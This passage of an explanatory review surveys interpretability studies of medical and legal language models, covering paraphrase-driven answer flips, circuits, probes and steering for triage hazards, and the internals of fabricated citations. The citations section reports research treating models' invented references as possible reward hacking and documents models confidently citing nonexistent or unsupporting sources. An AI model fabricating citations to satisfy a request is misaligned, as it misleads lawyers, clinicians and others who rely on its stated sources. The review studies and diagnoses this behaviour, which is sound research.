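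To find out why, they studied 158 clear flips in MedGemma 4B, Google's medical model with four billion parameters. Instead of drawing an attribution graph, they used a sparse autoencoder at layer 17, about halfway through the model. One feature, number 3818, often changed a great deal between the two wordings and seemed to respond to formal language. Its activity was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" but 23 for "Big heart?", which asks about the same condition. The word "evidence" didn't explain the feature's high activity, since a casual question containing it produced only 68.

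The researchers suggest that formal questions activate the feature and make the model more reluctant to answer "yes". To test this, they took the activations for the reworded question and removed only the change in feature 3818:

$$x_{\text{patched}}=x_{\text{reworded}}-\Delta f\,d$$

Here $\Delta f$ is how much the feature's activity changed and $d$ is the feature's direction. The intervention undid 44.8% of the shift between "yes" and "no" on average, and it restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases. It barely affected questions whose answers hadn't flipped.

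The feature clearly has an effect, but it explains only some of the flips. In 43 cases, removing the change in the feature undid less than a quarter of the shift. In one published example that goes against the explanation, the model answered "no" to "Does this show atelectasis?" and "yes" to the more formal "Is there evidence of lung collapse?"

Sadanandan and Behzadan also tried setting the feature to zero for every question. As an alternative that needs no access to activations, they rewrote each question in one fixed form, such as "Is cardiomegaly present in this chest radiograph?" The table gives results for 4,407 questions.

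| Change | Questions with a flipped answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature 3818 set to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Question rewritten in a fixed form | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Zeroing a different feature of similar strength left the flip rate almost unchanged, at 15.4%, so the effect depended on which feature was zeroed. However, a hospital could get about two-thirds of the benefit by standardising its questions instead, with a smaller loss of accuracy.

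Consistent answers aren't necessarily based on the X-ray, either. On one type of question, the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma changed its answer 9.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the smaller model. But when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image, the larger model gave the same answer 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the smaller one. Some of the larger model's consistency may come from giving the usual answer to such questions.

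#### From one feature to a circuit

The two researchers' group, SAIL Lab, has since proposed a second stage. *MedGemma Circuit Tools* describes a "candidate" circuit in which feature 3818 affects a feature at layer 29 that carries the yes-or-no decision. The original analysis used features from an autoencoder for a general Gemma model, so the lab has trained transcoders on MedGemma itself at both layers to test the idea again. The transcoders cover only two of the model's 34 layers, and the lab trained them only on the text of radiology reports. How well they work on the image part of the input is unknown, which is a serious gap because the model reads X-rays.

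The layer where a feature is easiest to see may also be the wrong place to fix the problem. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained small sets of extra weights at different layers of MedGemma to make it more consistent. The extra weights worked best in early layers, before the layer where feature 3818 appears. Feature 3818 may therefore pass on a difference that arises earlier.

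### A circuit for biomedical research questions

Transcoder graphs leave out how attention works, but other methods include it. In *Unveiling Biomedical Question Answering Pathways in Large Language Models*, a senior thesis at Brown University, Wang (2025) looked for the connections between attention heads and MLPs that matter most when a model answers questions about medical research. (Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens in different ways.) Wang tested the one-billion-parameter model Llama 3.2 1B on 100 yes-or-no questions from PubMedQA, each with the summary of a research paper.

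Wang compared each prompt with a version that left out the summary. Replacing every connection's value in turn would take a separate run each time, so Wang estimated the effects instead:

$$\text{effect}\approx(e_{\text{without}}-e_{\text{with}})\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{with}}}$$

Here $e$ is the value that a connection carries with or without the summary, and $L$ is the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. If a connection carries 2 with the summary and 0.5 without it, and each unit adds 0.4 to the preference, then losing the summary changes the preference by an estimated −0.6 through that connection. The connections with the largest effects form the circuit.

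Wang then fine-tuned the model on PubMedQA and repeated the search. The two versions shared only 17 of their 100 most important connections. Almost all the MLPs appeared in both circuits, but only about half the attention heads did. The fine-tuned circuit was more connected and did more of its computation in early layers, which Wang interprets as more efficient processing.

Part of the new circuit may make the model favor "yes" rather than help it read the research better. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 63% to 67%, but the fine-tuned model still scored 64% without the summaries, while the original dropped to 48%. The fine-tuned model answered "yes" to 99% of the questions whose answer was yes, but only 65% of its "yes" answers were right. These figures imply that always answering "yes" would have scored a little over 60%. Wang acknowledges that the training data had too many positive answers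 and that the model tends to say "yes" when unsure.

The small overlap is also hard to interpret without knowing how much two circuits from the *same* model would differ. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment on GPT-2 in which twenty searches, designed to avoid reusing connections, found several circuits with little in common for the same task. Repeating Wang's search on the same model with a different 100 questions would give a baseline. The circuit also consists of numbered components rather than labelled concepts, so it can't show whether the model connected a treatment to an outcome or matched words in the question to words in the summary.

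### Newer tools and larger models

Apart from Haiku, the models in these medical circuit studies have between one and four billion parameters. Gemma's false link between pneumococcus and tuberculosis may be weak evidence about a model that reliably and correctly identifies what causes each disease. Haiku dates from October 2024, and today's leading models are far more capable.

Tracing has spread to new kinds of input faster than to large open models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds attribution graphs for Gemma 3 4B as it processes images and text. MedGemma 4B is a medical version of that model, so researchers could adapt the method to trace an answer back to a shadow on an X-ray. They would probably have to adapt the transcoders too, because Tan and colleagues' unadapted ones worked badly.

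Researchers can also check a model's reasoning without interpreting every graph by hand. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) draws a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, measures the graph's structure, and trains a classifier to predict whether the step is correct. Medical researchers could try this with steps that doctors have marked as sound or unsound. The classifier would need to learn more than path length, since Gemma's path to tuberculosis had more steps than its path to HIV. It would also need to be tested on diseases left out of its training, in case it had only learned which diseases the model tends to get wrong.

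## What happens inside a model when it invents a citation

A lawyer loses little when a model declines to name a case it can't recall. Researchers explaining a fake citation therefore need to know why the model answered at all, as well as where the false details came from. The Anthropic team that traced why Claude 3.5 Haiku asked about preeclampsia also asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku apologised and said it couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name.

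In the attribution graph, features that respond to any conversation between a user and the assistant fed directly into a group of "can't answer" features, so Haiku seems to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened that default. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

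Interventions partly confirmed this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. Suppressing those features during the Jordan question sometimes made Haiku uncertain. But activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be far stronger than the features' natural activity to have an interesting effect. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

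An earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it recognises an athlete or a film. Steering models along these directions made them refuse questions about things they knew, or invent details about things they didn't. Two groups have found that whether a model recognises a name helps determine whether it answers.

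### A familiar author and the wrong paper

The Anthropic team found a false citation that Haiku seems to have produced because it recognised a researcher's name but lacked the information to answer the question. They asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Haiku declined to answer.

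Several of the features that had suppressed "can't answer" for Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them strongly, Haiku declined this question too. So Haiku probably answered because it recognised Karpathy, and then guessed a paper in the right field. A lawyer who asks for a case against a famous company could get a fake one for the same reason, if the model recognises the company but can't recall such a lawsuit.

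This evidence about citations comes from one author's name. A larger experiment suggests that familiarity is only part of the explanation, at least in open models. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) gave twelve open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, 900 questions about US federal case law, science and medicine. Some of the models were trained only to continue text, and the others were also trained to act as assistants.

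When the further-trained models received the question alone, about 34% of their answers contained a fabricated citation. Adding a request for at least two academic citations raised this to 74%. Asking instead for a long, detailed answer, without mentioning sources, raised it to 45%, so length explains only some of the rise. The names in the question were the same each time, so the models' familiarity with them can't explain the difference.

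Some of the rise is mechanical, because an answer with more citations has more chances to include a fake. Naboulsi also points out that the models may have been following the instruction to cite something. When the prompt instead said that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32% across all twelve models. A model's tendency to decline therefore depends on the user's instructions as well as on which names it recognises.

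### Separate signals for authors, titles and years

The familiar-name account explains little about which parts of a reference go wrong. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) studied each part separately. They asked nine open models for lists of 5, 10 or 15 papers on 50 computer-science topics, in eight citation styles, and collected about 108,000 references. They checked the title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year and DOI (a permanent identifier) against a database of publications. Another model with web search reviewed the doubtful cases, and two experts agreed with 93% of the labels in a sample of 200.

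Models got the authors wrong more often than any other part of a reference. In lists of 15 references, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, gave the right authors for 13% and the right title for 40%, and 8% were correct overall. The first two references in a list were more reliable than the rest, and citation style made no measurable difference.

The same model gave the right DOI for 54% of its references. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had memorised an unusual number of DOIs. But if only 40% of the titles were right, many of the DOIs counted as correct must have appeared beside wrong titles. The check may have accepted some DOIs that belonged to other real papers, which would be a serious problem for anyone using the same method to check the volume and page numbers of court cases.

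#### What the probes could read

Chen and colleagues then fed Qwen's finished references back through the model and trained a linear probe for each field, such as the title, using only the activations of that field's tokens. They split the references by topic so that no topic appeared in both the training set and the test set. The probes distinguished correct fields from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.92.

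The probes read each field after the model had written it, so they don't show whether the model was already likely to make an error before writing it. The researchers also didn't report a baseline that used only the words, which matters because surface details alone exposed many of the fake references in Naser's audit.

The year probe is the easiest to explain this way. It did best at layer 2 of 64, where the year is still easy to read from the input, and got worse at later layers, so it may have learned which years are often wrong. The author probe improved by about four points between layers 8 and 46, which suggests that the middle layers add some information about whether the names fit the reference.

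#### No general signal for fabrication

In Qwen, a probe trained to detect errors in one field of a reference, such as the title, was close to guessing on other fields, such as the authors or year, with an AUC between 0.46 and 0.59. If the model had a single signal for "this is made up", each probe should also have worked on the other fields, so this is good evidence against a simple detector that works on every part of a reference.

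The probes' failure to transfer between citation fields is weaker evidence that the model handles each kind of error separately. The activations for a year differ from those for a title in many ways unrelated to truth, and those differences may make a probe trained on one fail on the other. Chen and colleagues also repeated the test on Mistral-Small-24B, where probes transferred noticeably better between fields, so how separate the signals are depends on the model.

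Naboulsi tested a broader kind of transfer in Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. A probe trained on about 4,000 true and false statements, mostly general knowledge and science, had an AUC of 0.947 on similar statements but 0.434 on citations. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about the same on citations. A probe trained on citations reached 0.886 on citations from new questions. Each citation's activations were averaged over all its tokens, so this probe could combine information from every field of the citation.

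Searching for a pattern without labels has been less successful. Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, grouped a model's activations as it responded to false claims with fake citations and found no obvious pattern. The labels for the responses were rough, though, because the model that judged them couldn't check whether a source existed without internet access.

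### Neurons that affect false references

To find out whether Qwen uses the information that the probes read, Chen and colleagues looked for something to change. They examined *neurons*, the individual units inside an MLP. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the MLP's output, scaled by how active the neuron is. The researchers measured a neuron's contribution as

$$\text{contribution}_n=\frac{|a_n|\,\lVert w_n\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

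where $a_n$ is the neuron's activity, $w_n$ is the vector it adds and $y$ is the MLP's whole output. If a neuron has an activity of 2, its vector has length 0.5 and the output has length 20, its contribution is 0.05. Qwen has 27,648 neurons in each of its 64 layers, or about 1.77 million in total.

For each field, the researchers averaged each neuron's contribution over the field's tokens. They then trained a classifier to predict errors from these averages, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. With so many neurons, some will predict errors by luck, so they repeated the training 20 times on random halves of the data. They kept a neuron only if the classifier selected it in more than 60% of the repeats and its higher activity was associated with more errors.

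This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. When the researchers shuffled the labels and repeated the procedure, no neuron passed. The selected neurons are therefore consistently correlated with errors, at least in this set of references.

The researchers then generated new references while changing the activity of these neurons. The table shows the accuracy of the field that each set was supposed to affect.

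| Field | No change | Neurons at four times their activity | Neurons switched off | Random neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 4.7% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 27.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 31.6% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 38.1% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Quadrupling the activity of 224 neurons cut title accuracy from 76.3% to 4.7%, author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, although nearly all the output kept its required format. Doubling their activity left title accuracy at 73.2%. Chen and colleagues didn't amplify random neurons for comparison, so pushing any 224 neurons that far outside their normal range might cause a similar drop in accuracy.

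Switching the neurons off is a better test of whether they cause errors, because damaging the model is unlikely in itself to make references more accurate. Switching them off made titles and authors more accurate, barely changed DOIs, and made years and venues slightly less accurate. Each condition had at most 100 references, so the gain in titles amounts to six or seven references and could be due to chance.

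The comparison with random neurons looks more favourable. Switching off the selected neurons gave higher accuracy in four fields and practically the same in the fifth. Chen and colleagues left out the near-tie and reported p = 0.062, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With four fields, the test couldn't have given a lower value, because the chance of all four favouring the selected neurons by luck is

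$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^4=0.0625$$

Oddly, switching off a tiny number of random neurons cut title accuracy by 16 points, while switching off the 30 DOI neurons raised it slightly. If the random sets happened to be unusually harmful, the comparison would make the selected neurons look better than they are.

The experiment is promising evidence that a few neurons affect how accurately Qwen recalls titles and authors. It doesn't yet support a practical fix, and the researchers selected and tested neurons in only one model and one academic subject.

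### Wrong citations with the source in view

Many legal and medical tools give the model documents to cite, so it doesn't have to generate citations from memory. It can still cite the wrong document for a claim. In an example from *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly states that the usual adult dose of a drug is 100 mg a day but cites a document that gives 10 mg, so the citation is unsupported rather than fabricated.

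Dassen and colleagues wanted to separate what the model reads in the documents from what it recalls from training. They used the two parts of each layer as stand-ins. Attention brings in information from the documents, and the MLPs supply much of what the model has memorised. At the token for the source number, such as the "2" in "[Source: 2]", they measured four things:

- how closely the activations at the source number match those of the document text that the model attends to
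- how much attention goes to the very first token of the input, which models seem to use when combining information
- how large a change the MLP makes to the residual stream
- whether attention and the MLP push the residual stream in the same direction

The last of these is

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{v_{\text{attention}}\cdot v_{\text{MLP}}}{\lVert v_{\text{attention}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{MLP}}\rVert}$$

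where each $v$ is what that part adds to the stream. If attention adds (3, 0) and the MLP adds (4, 3), the agreement is $12/(3\times5)=0.8$. A value of 0 means that the two additions are unrelated, and −1 means that they oppose each other.

The researchers had Llama models with three and eight billion parameters write long reports from up to 15 documents. They used another model to check whether each cited document supported the claim, and its results agreed substantially with those of human assessors. The best classifiers using the four scores had an AUC of 0.715 for the smaller model and 0.737 for the larger one. Perplexity alone, a standard measure of how improbable a text is under the model's own predictions, gave 0.638 and 0.670.

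These scores are too low for lawyers to rely on the detector. About 19% of the larger model's citations were wrong. For every 100 citations, the detector would flag about 39, of which only 13 would be wrong, and it would miss another six wrong citations.

More surprisingly, the MLPs in both models made larger changes when the model cited the right document than when it cited the wrong one. If wrong citations came from relying too much on memory, the opposite should happen. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model uses memorized information to confirm the text it is given.

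That explanation is plausible, but the MLPs also process what attention has just brought in from the documents, so a large change could mean that the model is processing text from the source rather than using information from its training. Researchers could test this with documents about invented drugs, which the training data didn't cover, and check whether correct citations still come with large changes.

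Dassen and colleagues also conclude that the larger model uses a different strategy, in which reading and memory contribute separate information instead of reinforcing each other. The evidence for this is weak, because the result holds only for the features chosen for their most accurate classifier. With the other two classifiers, correct citations had higher agreement in both models.

### Adapting the tests to court cases

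Naboulsi's study appears to be the only one so far that includes US court cases when looking inside a model for signs of fake citations, but it doesn't give a separate result for them. The probe's AUC of 0.886 covers law, science and medicine together. If the model invents more citations in some subjects than in others, part of that score could come from the probe picking up differences between subjects.

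The legal labels are also the least reliable. The model that judged doubtful citations could search the web but had no access to a case-law database. Naboulsi warns that a quick search may confirm that a case with the right name exists, but not that the volume and page are correct. Some citations labelled "real" may therefore combine a real name with the wrong reference.

Chen and colleagues' design would catch that kind of error because it checks each field separately. No published study appears to have applied it to case citations. Researchers could ask an open model for cases on 50 legal topics, split each citation into its parts and check each part in a case-law database. The table shows what the labels should record and how a probe might predict them correctly without any information about the case.

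| Part | What to check | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Party names | Whether a case with these parties exists | Common parties such as "United States" make a name look real |
| Reporter, volume and page | Whether they lead to the named case | Some volume numbers are too high to exist |
| Court | Whether this court decided the case | The reporter often reveals the type of court |
| Year | Whether the court decided the case that year | Publishers number volumes in order, so the volume suggests the year |

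Some errors can't be assigned to one part of a citation. If a citation combines the name of one real case with the volume and page of another, either the name or the numbers could be wrong, depending on which case the citation should have identified. If the case is wholly invented, as Varghese was, it has no correct volume. Researchers should therefore record whether a case with that name exists, whether the numbers lead to any case, and whether the name and numbers belong to the same case.

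To rule out the shortcuts, researchers could include false citations whose parts fit together. For example, they could pair the name of a 2004 trial-court case with the volume and page of another trial-court case from the same year. The court, year and reporter would all be plausible, so a probe could detect the error only if the model's activations linked the case name to its correct volume and page.

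Case citations also offer a fairer test of whether one signal marks errors in several fields. Volume, page and year are all short numbers, so their activations should differ less than those for a title and a year. If a probe trained to detect wrong volumes still failed to detect wrong pages, that would be stronger evidence for separate signals than Chen and colleagues' result.

Researchers should also read the activations before the model writes each part of a citation. After the model has written "United States v. Legault," but before it writes "323", they could test whether a probe can predict whether the volume number will be right. Success would suggest that software could stop the model and search a database before the model writes a false number.

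Finding neurons for each part would follow the same steps as before, with random neurons as a comparison for amplification as well as suppression. The samples would need to be larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise like the one in titles, from 76.3% to 82.8%, researchers would need about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.763\times0.237+0.828\times0.172)}{0.065^2}\approx600$$

references in each condition, assuming that errors are independent. The first two numbers set the usual 5% threshold and the 80% chance of success.

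To test the familiar-name account, researchers could run a different experiment, asking a model for a decision in a lawsuit that never happened between a famous company and an invented one, and comparing the result with a request about two invented companies. If the account holds for law, the model should invent more decisions when it recognises one of the parties, and suppressing its features for familiar names should make it decline to answer. Researchers could build the question set with the method used for Naboulsi's 100 legal questions without a real answer, in which software checked each invented case against existing ones to make sure none was similar.

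### Real citations that misstate the law

A detector that caught every invented case would still miss many bad citations. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) warns about models that are given the right legal material but misstate a case's holding or credit a legal standard to the wrong authority. A fabrication detector would probably also accept an accurate citation to *Abood*, the overruled decision on union fees, because the case is real.

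Dassen and colleagues' detector comes closer, since it looks for signs that the cited document supports the sentence. But the supporting passage may come from a dissenting judge's opinion, which isn't the court's ruling. The sentence would then be wrong about the law even though the document supports it word for word.

A detector also wouldn't show whether the model can identify when a precedent applies. Suppose two briefs cite the same real case, which the plaintiff won because the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement. The defendant in the first brief also signed one, but the defendant in the second didn't. A lawyer needs the model to treat the two briefs differently, but a perfect fabrication detector would give the same result for both because the case exists.

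## Intervening on a model to see whether it uses what it encodes

A patient writes to a clinic about chest pain, and the language model that sorts the messages replies that no action is needed. But a linear probe detects an emergency in the model's activations. The model may have represented the emergency and not used it in its reply, or the probe, rather than the model, may have derived the urgency from the words in the message. Researchers can test this by changing the activations and checking whether the reply changes.

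### Why a model may not use decodable information

Suppose the activations at one layer consist of only two numbers, and the second is 1 for emergencies and 0 for everything else. If the later layers compute the answer from the first number alone, a probe can detect every emergency from the second number, but changing that number will never change the answer.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the overlap is usually partial. If the model's tendency to recommend urgent care depends on a direction $u$, then adding a steering vector of strength $\alpha$ in the direction $v$ (of length 1) changes that tendency by roughly

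$$\alpha\,(u\cdot v)=\alpha\,\lVert u\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. If $\cos\theta$ is 0.12, a push of strength 10 does no more than a push of 1.2 along $u$ itself.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two groups perfectly. But a direction that detected invented things was about 83 degrees from the direction that made the model decline to answer. Making a feature that responded to unfamiliar names up to 50 times stronger produced no extra refusals. A single direction did both detect and switch off another behaviour, wrapping output in code formatting.

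The angle from a detection direction can't by itself predict which behaviours researchers can steer. Galeone and colleagues found two directions, about 83 degrees apart, that both detected invented things almost perfectly, so there was no single detection direction to measure from.

Probes can also detect information well at one token and poorly at another. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 60 triage cases, in which the model decides how urgently a patient needs care. At the tokens of the case description, probes detected emergencies with an AUC of at least 0.95. At the token just before a multiple-choice answer, the AUC was 0.87 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for Qwen3 8B.

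The Qwen probe performed close to chance at that point, yet Qwen then answered 45 of the 60 cases correctly. Later layers may have retrieved the information from the case description, or the sparse autoencoder that supplied the probe's input may have lost it. So an unsuccessful probe doesn't show that a model lacks the information.

The form of the question also matters. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), models almost always identified the right direction of cause and effect when choosing between A and B, but often got it wrong when answering yes or no. Replacing the activations for a wrong answer with those from a similar question helped Qwen 2.5 7B much more than adding one average direction did. But the replacement came near the end of the model, so it may have carried over little more than the other question's answer.

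Studying only a model's mistakes can make it look as if the model has knowledge it doesn't use. On a yes-or-no question, every wrong "no" should have been a "yes", so a classifier could correct every mistake by reversing the model's answer, without using any information the model had ignored. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a mathematical counterexample to inferring unused knowledge from such corrections.

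### Missed hazards in 400 triage cases

The best-known medical test of this problem is *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave two open models 400 cases, including 144 that physicians had judged to contain a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%), while a linear probe on its activations had an AUC of 0.982. The researchers subtracted the 45% from the AUC and reported a 53-point gap between what the model encodes and what it outputs.

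AUC measures how well a probe ranks cases, while sensitivity is the share of hazards a system flags. A system that flagged every message would have a sensitivity of 100% but an AUC of 0.5. Accuracy is a fairer comparison because it applies to both the probe and Qwen. The probe was right in about 96% of cases and Qwen in about 70%, a gap of about 26 points.

The scoring also understated Qwen's sensitivity. Software counted a reply as a detection only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call your doctor" or "urgent care", so advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider" counted as a miss. With a refined list, Qwen's sensitivity rose to 73%. Even this may be too low, because 37 of the hazards concerned privacy or patients not taking their prescriptions, and good advice about those need not sound urgent.

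The probe also had the advantage of learning from hundreds of cases that the physicians had labelled, while Qwen received only a general instruction to look for hazards. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the probe learned what these physicians counted as a hazard. Giving Qwen labelled examples in its prompt would help test this.

#### What the probe may have detected

A physician wrote 200 of the cases, including 132 hazards, and the other 200 were real patient messages, including only 12 hazards. A probe could therefore do well by recognising the physician's writing.

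Suppose a classifier knew only the source of each case and scored every physician-written case above every real message. The chance that a random hazard came from the physician and a random benign case came from a patient is $\tfrac{132}{144}\times\tfrac{188}{256}\approx0.673$. The chance that both came from the same source, which leaves the classifier guessing, is about 0.305. Its AUC would be

$$0.673+\frac{0.305}{2}\approx0.83$$

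without any medical information at all.

The actual probe must have detected more than this. Even if all its ranking errors involved pairs of physician-written cases, its AUC on those pairs would be about 0.92. But if all the errors involved pairs of real messages, which are what a clinic would receive, its AUC on those pairs could be as low as 0.70. Basu and colleagues don't separate the two sources in the main results or the appendix.

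They also don't compare the probe with a words-only baseline. At layer 0, before most of the model's processing, the probe already had an AUC of 0.96. The probe averaged the activations over all the tokens in a case, so at that depth it had little more to go on than which words the case contained. The study shows that the text of these cases reveals the hazards and that Qwen often failed to flag them, but not that Qwen had recognised the hazards it missed.

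#### Attempts to correct the misses

The second model, Steerling-8B, passes its computations through 33,732 named medical concepts that researchers can turn up or down. Basu and colleagues adjusted those concepts in Steerling and tried three other interventions on Qwen. The table shows one result for each method and two random controls.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
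|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard concepts in Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppressing random concepts in Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Strengthening 20 sparse-autoencoder features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Adding a random direction at layer 23, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

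In Steerling, changing the hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones. Setting them to high levels taken from correctly detected hazards gave almost the same result as suppressing them. It corrected 19 misses but lost 24 detections. Almost all the concepts were barely active before any change, so the model's information may have bypassed them.

The result for the autoencoder features is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But random features had no effect either, and the study includes no test showing that this procedure could change any answer. The autoencoder was also poor by current standards. It learned from only 62,662 tokens, all from the same 400 cases, and used an average of 1,455 features per token, too many to count as sparse.

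The last two methods are nearly the same. Both subtract the average activations for missed hazards from the average for detected ones and add the difference at the final token. At layer 23, this corrected 24% of the misses and lost 6% of the correct detections. At strength 5, this direction produced a net gain of 10 cases, while a random direction produced a net loss of 6, so it probably carried some relevant information.

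The results still don't show that the direction improves triage, because the researchers built and tested it on the same cases and don't report its effect on the 256 benign ones. A direction that made Qwen recommend a doctor more often, regardless of the message, would correct misses and lose few detections, but it would also cause more false alarms. Since the refined list of phrases cut the number of misses from 79 to 39, some "corrections" may have been changes in wording.

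A smaller gap between knowledge and action isn't always an improvement. In the cancer treatment test, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least likely to state the right next step in its reasoning and then leave it out of its decision. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to commit to some action, often the wrong one.

### Steering towards the right diagnosis

Interventions on medical concepts sometimes work. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, found directions for 17 broad groups of disease, such as circulatory and respiratory disease, in eleven open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They gave each model hospital notes, asked it to choose the group that the main diagnosis belonged to, and added the direction for the correct group at the last token.

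In the base version of Qwen3 8B, adding the correct group's direction raised the probability of the correct answer from 38% to about 44%. This increase was 4.4 points larger than the increase from random directions of the same strength. Subtracting the correct group's direction made the right answer less likely. In two of the Gemma models, the correct direction did no better than random ones.

In the Qwen models, probes could decode the disease group about equally well at every depth, but steering had its largest effects in later layers. In Qwen3 8B, steering later layers had more than ten times the effect of steering at other depths where the group was just as easy to decode. An intervention's failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept.

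When models wrote a diagnosis in their own words, steering added 1.1 to 2.3 correct diagnoses per hundred cases. This gain depended on the researchers supplying the right disease group. They argue that a hospital often knows the relevant specialty in advance. But a heart patient's new breathlessness may come from the lungs, and steering towards the wrong group made the answers worse. The experiment shows that the models can use a correct hint added to their activations, but not that they can correct a diagnosis without one.

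*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a model that researchers fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. Afterward, it recommended urgent care in 10.8% of its answers, down from about 29%. Patching in activations from the original model at layer 22 raised the rate again, while patching at layer 3 had almost no effect. This method requires an earlier version of the model without the fault, which a clinic doesn't have if its model has always missed certain hazards.

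### Mistakes on questions a model usually gets right

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, looked for questions that a model usually answers correctly, because the model then has the information it needs, at least on the correct attempts. Llama 3.1 8B answered each of 10,178 MedQA questions ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. If at least six of the ten answers to a question were right, Liu labelled any wrong answer longer than 200 tokens as "overthinking".

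The study doesn't establish that long reasoning caused the mistakes, though the name "overthinking" suggests it did. More than 99% of all wrong answers passed the length threshold, so the label mostly identifies occasional mistakes on questions the model can usually answer. Liu uses the term only to describe this pattern.

A probe distinguished these overthinking mistakes from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing "other". It recognised 90% of the other mistakes but only 34% of the overthinking ones. The study's abstract reports 71.6% as the balanced accuracy, which is the average success rate for the two groups, but its results give a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. The probe found a signal, but a much weaker one than the near-perfect signal in the triage study.

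The probe also read the activations after the model had finished its answer. Before the model started writing, when a correction would have been most useful, a probe identified overthinking with a balanced accuracy of only 54.4%, against 50% for guessing.

#### Steering without improvement

Liu tried 29 steering settings, varying the direction, strength and layers. None reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. The best raised it by 1.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the worst lowered it by 12.1. Each test could have missed a gain of about two points, but a large benefit from any of these settings is unlikely.

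Unlike the triage study, this one shows that the steering procedure worked. The same code raised the number of borderline requests Llama refused from 4 to as many as 9 out of 50. On the medical questions, steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in the conditions where Liu compared them. But the interventions corrected no more mistakes than they caused.

One reason may be that the direction for overthinking overlaps with activity the model needs to answer correctly. When Liu removed the direction, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made little difference on a smaller set of questions. Steering changes everything along the direction, even though a probe can use only part of the mixed signal.

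A small neural network that adjusted its correction to each activation vector did better. It corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points. This suggests that the limit comes partly from adding the same direction to every case, rather than from intervention itself.

Asking the model each question ten times and taking the most common answer was much simpler and worked better still, raising accuracy by 7.4 points to 72.7%. Voting corrects every overthinking mistake by definition, since most answers to those questions are right, but that didn't guarantee an overall gain on new questions. Many of these failures therefore look more like slips that vary between attempts than stable knowledge the model can't express. Voting takes ten times as much computation and doesn't help when the model is usually wrong.

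### Switching off neurons for legal questions

Researchers studying legal reasoning have used a more drastic intervention. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that matter most for legal questions in seven open models, the largest with 20 billion parameters. They counted units in the attention parts as neurons, as well as those in the MLPs.

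The researchers' three legal tests came from China, the United States and Switzerland. In CaseHOLD, the American test, the model chooses which of five possible holdings matches a cited case. For comparison, they included medical questions, mathematics, translation and PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense with two choices per question.

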